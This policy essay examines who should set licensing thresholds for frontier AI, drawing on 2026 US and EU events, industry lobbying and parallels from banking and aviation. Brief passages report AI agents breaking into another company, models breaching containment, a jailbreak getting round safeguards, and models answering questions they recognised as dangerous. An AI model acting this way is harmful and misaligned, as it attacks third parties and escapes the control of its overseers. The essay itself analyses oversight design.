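Altman asked for a licensing agency in May 2023, but OpenAI had also sent European regulators a white paper favouring narrow interpretations of the rules for high-risk general-purpose systems. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the white paper as an example of the risk of capture. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

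By May 2025, a different party controlled the Senate, and Altman's public advice had changed too. Tech Brew (2025) reported that he called prior government approval of models "disastrous". Lima-Strong's summary of the hearing for Tech Policy Press applies the same word to proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release. These are different policies, since a developer can vet its own model without anyone's permission. Altman also said he didn't think the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, though it could help. All four company witnesses, including Smith, urged a hands-off approach.

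OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 later that year. It warned the governor that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) found that every American frontier AI company opposed strong regulation to some degree.

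In August 2026, a month after it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. In early September, Altman called the US government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's case for mandatory national rules based on capability. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported but does not mention the lobbying against it.

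Lehane asks for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, which a government could require without licensing anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator can't block a model's release under the federal blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI has therefore gone from requesting licences in 2023 to opposing prior approval, and then to supporting compulsory duties that don't include prior approval.

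OpenAI could have changed its mind for honest reasons. Astra was much better at hacking than earlier models, and OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company. Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered several California bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also connects the request to agents that went rogue.

Another, less flattering explanation is that the incidents made regulation more likely, and a company that expects a law would rather help to write it. OpenAI had already paid for new safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its competitors pay for them too. In early 2024, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described this strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that it spends little more while its rivals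 have to catch up. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" against smaller firms, but that the protections might also be necessary.

Some details don't fit the moat explanation well. Lehane wants the national rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not start-ups, and warns against entrenching incumbents. If Congress followed that advice, the rules would mostly burden OpenAI's largest rivals, which can afford them. They would affect a start-up only as it approached the frontier, though that is also when it would begin to threaten OpenAI.

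The record therefore doesn't establish OpenAI's motives, because the company could have made the same requests in 2026 out of fear or calculation. But its advice has depended on when a government asked. Officials who consulted OpenAI in May 2023, May 2025 and September 2026 would have received three different answers about whether developers should need the state's approval to release a model, and would have been unwise to treat any of them as a settled technical finding.

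### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking shows what can happen when a company's own measurements determine how strictly a rule applies to it. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Under Basel II, a set of international standards published in 2004, large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. This seemed sensible because the banks knew their borrowers better than any official did.

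*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied the results using data on individual loans in Germany. German banks switched to their own models in stages, so the study could compare loans under those models with loans still under the older rules. An earlier version of the paper found that the banks' estimates of default were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If 2% of a group of loans default and the model predicts 1%, the bank is holding capital for loans half as likely to default as the ones it has.

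Two findings suggest that the banks' underreporting of risk was more than honest error. Banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. They also charged higher interest on the loans they made under the new approach, so they apparently knew these loans were riskier. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. In a later brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues report that the total credit risk of financial institutions rose, and they argue for simpler and more transparent rules.

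The closest parallel in AI is a capability threshold that developers apply to themselves. The German regulator wrote the formula for capital requirements, and the banks supplied one of its inputs. A licensing authority might likewise set the threshold and let each developer test its own models. Weak elicitation would then make a model seem less capable, just as an optimistic default estimate made a loan seem less risky. A compute threshold is less vulnerable to this because officials can check a developer's figures against a cloud provider's records. The study is weaker evidence on whether companies should advise on where to set the threshold, because a bank's optimistic estimate lowered only its own requirement, while bad advice about a threshold would affect every developer.

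Banking supervisors can also compare predicted loan defaults with actual ones, because thousands of loans default every year. AI regulators can't check a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk this way, because there is no comparable record of catastrophes. But a regulator with access to the model can repeat a developer's test, which a banking supervisor can't do with a loan.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

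The US government went further in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft designs meet its requirements. According to AirInsight, these representatives were meant to act for the FAA while Boeing employed them. The Boeing 737 MAX passed through this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

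The House Transportation Committee (2020) investigated the crashes and found that Boeing had withheld an important test result. In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS activating when it shouldn't have, and called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share this result and argued that one should.

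The committee also documented several cases in which the authorised employees failed to tell the FAA about possible safety problems. Some had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on. The FAA's own staff could not always make up for this, because managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Fortune (2020) notes that these are the conclusions of the committee's majority staff, so the wording may be partly political, but the simulator result is a specific fact that doesn't depend much on who reported it.

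Boeing knew that the 737 MAX needed certification. The dispute was about whether the aircraft met the FAA's requirements, whereas an AI threshold decides which models need permission at all. A new AI regulator would also lack the FAA's long experience and detailed written standards, so it would be less able to notice missing evidence. But the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became very safe, so one disaster doesn't show that delegation always fails. The FAA also could not easily have hired enough engineers to replace those employees.

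### Safeguards

The unreported simulator test is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose data. A licensing law could make developers hand over the results of every relevant experiment, including unfavourable ones, and penalise them for leaving any out. In the invented example, the regulator would then have all 24 results from the leader and the challenger instead of the eight they chose to submit. It would still have to choose between dividing by 5 and dividing by 20, but it would know that this was a judgement about caution. The regulator should collect the data before it publishes any candidate thresholds, because a company that doesn't know where the line might fall will find it harder to select facts that help its case.

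Advice can remain voluntary, but the regulator should publish it along with a record of meetings. The regulator could also require each company that recommends a figure to list which of its own models the figure would cover and which known rivals' models it would add or remove. In the example, that table would have shown that the leader gave up nothing by its proposal. Publication matters because much of the advice is private. During negotiations over a Senate bill in September 2026, OpenAI lobbied Congress publicly and privately, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Even formal comments can be hard to find, and Tran and colleagues had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 that agencies hadn't made public. However, most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb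 industry influence.

Publication is more useful if someone has a reason to look for mistakes. The challenger has both the motive and the expertise to point out what the leader's four experiments left out. A regulator could give rivals, open-model developers and university researchers time to criticize each proposal before it decides. This works when companies disagree, but if they all want a higher threshold, as they reportedly did in Europe, the regulator needs someone whose job is to argue for a lower one. The literature that Wei and colleagues review suggests appointing public advocates for this. One of their interviewees thought that outsiders most needed access before anyone had drafted a proposal, because the early framing largely determines what the law will look like.

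Consultation also takes time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 during a six-month consultation. The regulator could set a temporary threshold in the meantime, provided the law lets it raise or lower that threshold afterwards.

Officials should make the final decision and publish their reasons. The FAA's experience suggests that managers who overrule their technical staff should have to explain why in writing. Officials also need some distance from the companies, which has been hard to keep in Washington. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This doesn't prove that the aide did anything improper, but a rule against moving straight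 from writing a threshold to working for a company it covers would remove the suspicion. It might also deter engineers who plan to return to industry, who are often best able to tell when a developer's figures look wrong.

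## What happened when the US government set its own threshold in 2026?

In 2026 the US government tried to set a threshold with its own experts. It gave the job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computer networks and protects American ones. Because of this expertise, the NSA depends less on AI companies to explain which abilities are dangerous than most regulators would.

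### From Claude Mythos Preview to the June order

The government acted because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. Anthropic announced the model's hacking ability in April.

By early May the White House was considering several responses. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that one was an executive order giving the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. A working group of technology executives and officials would design the process. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

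Axios also reported an option that "could be some form of licensing or approval", linked to the limits that developers place on government use of their models. Such a licence would depend on a company's contract terms rather than its model's capabilities. In the same week, Google, xAI and Microsoft agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, test their models before deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

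President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

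### How a model becomes "covered"

The Federal Register published the signed order, Executive Order 14409, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary framework. The departments were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, among others.

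The agencies use a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other officials from the Department of War. NIST, the civilian body with the most experience of writing technical standards, has a say in the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it before making the determination.

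The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA director determines. Its literal meaning is that the director sets the threshold, which others could then apply to each model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the order as letting the director decide whether a particular model qualifies. In that case, two models with the same score could in principle be classified differently.

Through the framework, a developer can do three things:

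- ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

In the text, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, though much of the press described them as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public.

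The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Latham & Watkins called the order "light-touch" in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers could not opt out of the NSA's part in the order, because the agency must build and maintain its test even if no developer cooperates. A developer can withhold a model before release, but the NSA could presumably test it once it was on sale.

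### Export controls on two of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or making them available to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

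Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models that night. The letter didn't forbid American citizens to use them, but the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable them for every customer to be sure of complying.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that Anthropic examined the technique and concluded that it amounted to asking the model to read some code and find the flaws. Anthropic said that defenders do this routinely and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do it too. Commerce was willing to restore Fable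 if Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, but the two sides disagreed about whether it was a real problem.

If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a consistent rule would have covered both companies' models or neither. Outsiders couldn't check this, because Commerce hadn't published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, and had no general threshold to compare the models with. The letter named two models instead. Naming models avoids having to define "highly capable", but other developers can't tell whether their models will be named next.

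Commerce first let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners, then withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, referred to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for an item reaching someone who shouldn't have it. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a broader worry in Washington that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He could have meant that Anthropic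 had fixed the jailbreak, but the word is too vague to be sure.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 broadly on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. Instead, it offered a limited preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request, and Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation, Altman's remark and the Axios report. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

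The government restricted Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's before it was required to have a threshold, since the agencies had until 1 August to finish the test and the framework. It may have used an early version of the NSA's test, but it hasn't said so.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

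According to people briefed on those meetings, whose accounts Axios published in *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. By their account, the model would sit in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

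This definition doesn't obviously match the order, which mentions only cyber capability. A model might have to pass the classified test and also be closed and state of the art, or the framework might just be describing in plain language what the test is meant to find. "State of the art" is a relative standard, so a dangerous model could stop being covered once other models surpassed it.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They wrote in a letter that the government had "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and it appears to have remained unpublished in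 early December.

By then the administration had added another arrangement that needs no threshold, because it applies to whichever companies sign it. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move away from the June order and towards what Trump called "self-policing". On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates for some of their commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

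Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that another order, signed on 29 September, called for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. The definition is unlikely to help with licensing, because the same order directs the government to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so it would have to cover even an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

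### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It accepts that no single step did this, but the administration has decided what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them to the public. Because Commerce had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, the Center thinks that every later request carried an implicit threat and that OpenAI's agreement to delay GPT-5.6 was not really voluntary.

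Some people on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*) that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute was milder, calling the order itself imperfect but "a step in the right direction", according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

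The administration describes its policy differently. The order commits the government to working with companies and avoiding "overly burdensome regulation", and sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. Trump had postponed an earlier, broader draft. The controls on Anthropic were imposed under export law, covered access by foreigners, and ended after Commerce reassessed the risk. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview. On secrecy, the White House official told Axios that the government needn't "broadcast" information to everyone just because it is unclassified, and that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading ones.

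The export controls don't contradict the wording of the order's clause on licensing, although the Center calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. The clause prevents anyone from reading Section 3 as authority for a licence, and Commerce didn't rely on Section 3. But the clause gives developers little protection, since the government can demand a licence under another law. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so a developer couldn't sue on the basis of the clause alone.

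If licensing means needing permission first, the three episodes differ in whether they qualify. The order does not, because a developer can decline to take part and release its model anyway. The letter to Anthropic was literally a licensing requirement, though it applied to one company and came after release. It restricted only foreign access, but Anthropic's reaction suggests that for a large public service this has much the same effect as restricting release.

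The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify. The government had made a request, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to accept it, although "the green light" sounds like permission. The Center infers that OpenAI feared the same treatment as Anthropic, which is plausible because OpenAI agreed while Anthropic's models were still restricted. There is less support for the claim that the government punishes companies for refusing reviews, because Anthropic attributes the restrictions to a jailbreak, not to a refusal to submit a model.

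A developer could settle much of this by declining a review and releasing a strong model anyway. If the developer faced no consequences, the administration's account would look right. No developer is publicly known to have tried this, as would be expected whether they were all afraid to or all found the reviews useful.

The Center also worries about abuse. Officials could secretly name one political party as a trusted partner and leave out the other, or hold back a model while a favoured competitor released its own. Some suspicion of the June letter is understandable, because the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the company's dealings with the Defense Department. The Center doesn't claim to know that the letter was retaliation, and allows that the action may have been legitimate.

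One of the administration's harshest critics wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic, which lost its products for 18 days, took a similar position during the dispute. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Both accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release, but they object to its doing so without a public rule.

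### How good is the threshold?

The NSA's threshold is closer than any earlier law or bill to what Smith and Altman said in 2023 that they preferred. It measures a dangerous ability directly, so it could cover the hypothetical modifier's hacking model, which most of the other tests missed. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the combination of classified tests and a process for identifying covered models as an important step.

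But the threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not be covered if it was bad at hacking. Cyber capability is probably the easiest place for a government to start, because the NSA already employs people who can judge whether an attack is impressive, and testers can run an attack on a simulated network without harming anyone. Biology would need different experts and tests. The president could add biology by amending the order, but the current text doesn't allow the NSA to add it.

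A test of capability also doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards work. The June letter apparently concerned a jailbreak. Two models could be equally good at hacking, but one might refuse nearly every dangerous request while the other complies after a simple trick. Both would fall on the same side of the threshold, and officials would have to deal with the difference in the review that followed.

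The framework reportedly excludes open models, which leaves a larger gap. If the invented modifier published its model's weights, the framework wouldn't cover the model, even though anyone could then use it to attack a hospital. A review before release is arguably more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw an open model afterwards. In August, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

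Developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered, so they have to ask the government. This is tolerable for a company that talks to the government every week, and the order lets it ask while the model is still under development. A large developer can also learn roughly where a secret threshold lies. Suppose it scores its models from 0 to 100 on a private hacking test that closely tracks the government's. If a model that scores 50 isn't covered and one that scores 75 is, the threshold is between them. Four well-chosen questions would narrow the range from 100 points to about six. A large developer could ask about four versions of a model in one year, while a start-up that trains one model a year would need four years.

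Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but a developer can still avoid the threshold by declining to take part.

Nobody outside the government can check the results. The public doesn't know how many runs the NSA does, which harness it uses or how it treats uncertain results, and any of these could decide whether a model is covered. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might be able to dispute its own result, but it couldn't show that a rival's model had received easier treatment.

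The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks, because publishing them would spoil the test and might help attackers. Publishing a description of the threshold would do much less harm, and OpenAI already publishes descriptions of its own High and Critical levels. The case is weakest for the framework, because it contains the procedures and the White House concedes that it isn't classified.

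The threshold's main strength is that the NSA can update it quickly, replacing an outdated task or moving the pass mark without the slow rulemaking that an ordinary agency usually goes through. But developers may not find out that the threshold has moved until they next ask, and a later president could abolish the whole system by executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order in 2025.

### The developers' part in it

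Under the order, government agencies develop the test themselves but design the framework "with AI developers". The order's text on the test mentions developers only as people who may receive the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, according to Axios. Officials had also briefed executives from all three companies on their early plans in the spring.

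The public doesn't know whether developers helped to build the test. They may have suggested tasks, explained how to get the best performance from their models, or commented on the pass mark. They may equally have only supplied models. The NSA would need at least the models from developers to test them before release, so even a government with its own experts depends on developers for access. The government also can't learn from a cyber test what a developer expects its next model to do.

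*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), published in The Next Web, reports that the government largely left small and open-source developers out of the August preview. The companies that attended know how a review works and can plan a release around it, while those that weren't invited have to decide whether to volunteer for a process they haven't read about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Trahan's view that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

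Secrecy also rules out most of the safeguards against capture. A rival can't challenge a biased selection of evidence if it doesn't know that anyone submitted evidence. And if a developer contributed tasks to the test, it would know part of the test in advance, unlike its competitors.

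## Who else could supply the knowledge?

Developers have a stake in where a licensing threshold falls, and outsiders can't check the NSA's threshold. Governments could also turn to public testing institutes, independent scientists, research centres, an industry body or private auditors, or create a new agency with its own experts. None of these is likely to know as much about the next model as the company building it. They differ most in whether developers have to show them anything, and in who can cut off their money or access when they report something unwelcome.

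### Public testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ government staff to test advanced models. Taxpayers fund both, so developers can't cut their budgets. But both depend on voluntary agreements to see models before release, and a developer that expected a bad result could refuse access.

When the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, it reported how many of its runs completed the simulated attack, so outsiders could work out how uncertain the result was. A regulator could use figures like these from such a body to set a threshold without relying on Anthropic's own tests.

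The American centre, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a weaker position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISSI's budget would pay for about ten engineers and leave nothing for computing.

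The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the administration dismissed one within days of hiring him. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the dismissal to his earlier job at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. A rule against hiring from the leading developers would protect the centre's independence, but it would exclude many of the people who know how to train and test these models.

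By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but a regulator outside the White House can't make much use of unpublished test results.

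CAISSI still helps produce some public work. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

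A test like this could help extend a capability threshold beyond hacking. But its accuracy score doesn't show how much a correct answer would help someone make a weapon, so officials would need evidence about that before choosing a pass mark. Scale keeps the questions from developers, which makes the scores more trustworthy. Scale isn't entirely independent of the industry, though, because Meta bought about 49% of it in 2025.

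### The EU's scientific panel

The EU can draw on a standing panel of scientists. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 in their personal capacity, so they don't represent their employers. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold.

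This lets the panel correct for the compute threshold's errors one model at a time. If published tests showed that the hypothetical rich firm's model was very good at hacking, the panel could alert the AI Office without waiting for the threshold to change. But outside scientists usually learn what a model can do only after its release, which is too late to help decide whether to license that release.

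The Act lets the panel advise the AI Office on which models to classify as having systemic risk and help develop methods for evaluating them, but the Commission decides whether to change the 10^25 threshold. The panel also has no direct power over developers, so it has to ask the Commission to request any information it needs from them.

So far the panel has mostly helped with enforcement. It held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every case where a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

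The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November in Brussels, five months after its members were appointed. Members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission mentions no alerts and no review of the compute threshold. The panel was still deciding what to work on, which is normal for a new committee but slow compared with the development of the models it is meant to monitor.

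### Federally funded research centres

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed an outside check on the NSA. It interprets executive order 14409 as letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the NSA's test harness made some models look weaker than they were, the agency could misjudge them, and nobody outside it would be able to catch the error.

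The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres for the government. The Federation suggests four: MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess.

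Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them. The extra assessment would take time and money, though the Federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts.

The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. A centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's test is flawed. Congress could reduce this risk by having another department choose the assessor and by requiring the assessor to report disagreements to a congressional committee as well as to the NSA.

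The proposal would also leave the benchmark classified. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", but not the threshold that makes a model subject to review. Assessors could find technical mistakes, but developers and the public still wouldn't know the threshold.

### An industry body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by the industry. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Thomas had proposed a similar arrangement for AI in April, and Google had adopted the idea in June.

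The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". At first, developers would submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, developers could deploy a Frontier-class model in the United States only if it passed. This would in effect be a licence to release, and the industry-funded body would decide which developers needed one.

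Hassabis would apply the same threshold to all models, open or closed, including foreign ones, and exempt those below it. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop any that no longer distinguished between models. It would consult the leading developers on the tests at first, but later write its own and keep them secret. He suggests a board with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and expects testing to require a lot of money for staff and computing.

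Making testing compulsory would change developers' incentives. Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry "significant prestige", so while testing is voluntary, a developer has a reason to score as high as it can. Once a high score means that a model needs approval, a developer just above the threshold has a reason to score lower. The body would need secret tests and serious elicitation of models' capabilities before testing became compulsory, or it would stop getting honest results.

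The proposal quickly attracted support. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny of advanced models before release. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

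Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor, and that the White House was reviewing it. Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but it was still a proposal in early December.

FINRA's record on classification, the task that matters most here, is not very reassuring. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. Kahn also cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages found occasional fines cheaper than compliance. SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of FINRA, but FINRA's year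 without using the label is still a worrying precedent for a body that would decide which of its own funders need approval.

FINRA also has much more legal backing and oversight than an AI body would have at first. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and the SEC must approve its work, while an AI body would begin with standards its own industry had helped to write. They cite Better Markets, an advocacy group, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of an AI safety nonprofit, understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" for making the plan mandatory.

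#### Who should own the threshold?

Thomas supports an industry body but would give control of the threshold to a federal supervisor and let the body only advise on it. The threshold would determine who pays the costs of membership and who votes on the rules, so existing members would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage. For example, they could keep a new rival out of rule-making by setting the threshold above its models, then lower it once they had written rules that suited their own products.

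He would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which he says only a handful of models on the market exceed, and have the supervisor later replace it with a capability test. The supervisor could also designate individual developers who had clearly arranged their work to avoid the rule. This is close to the sequence Smith proposed in 2023, but it specifies who would carry it out.

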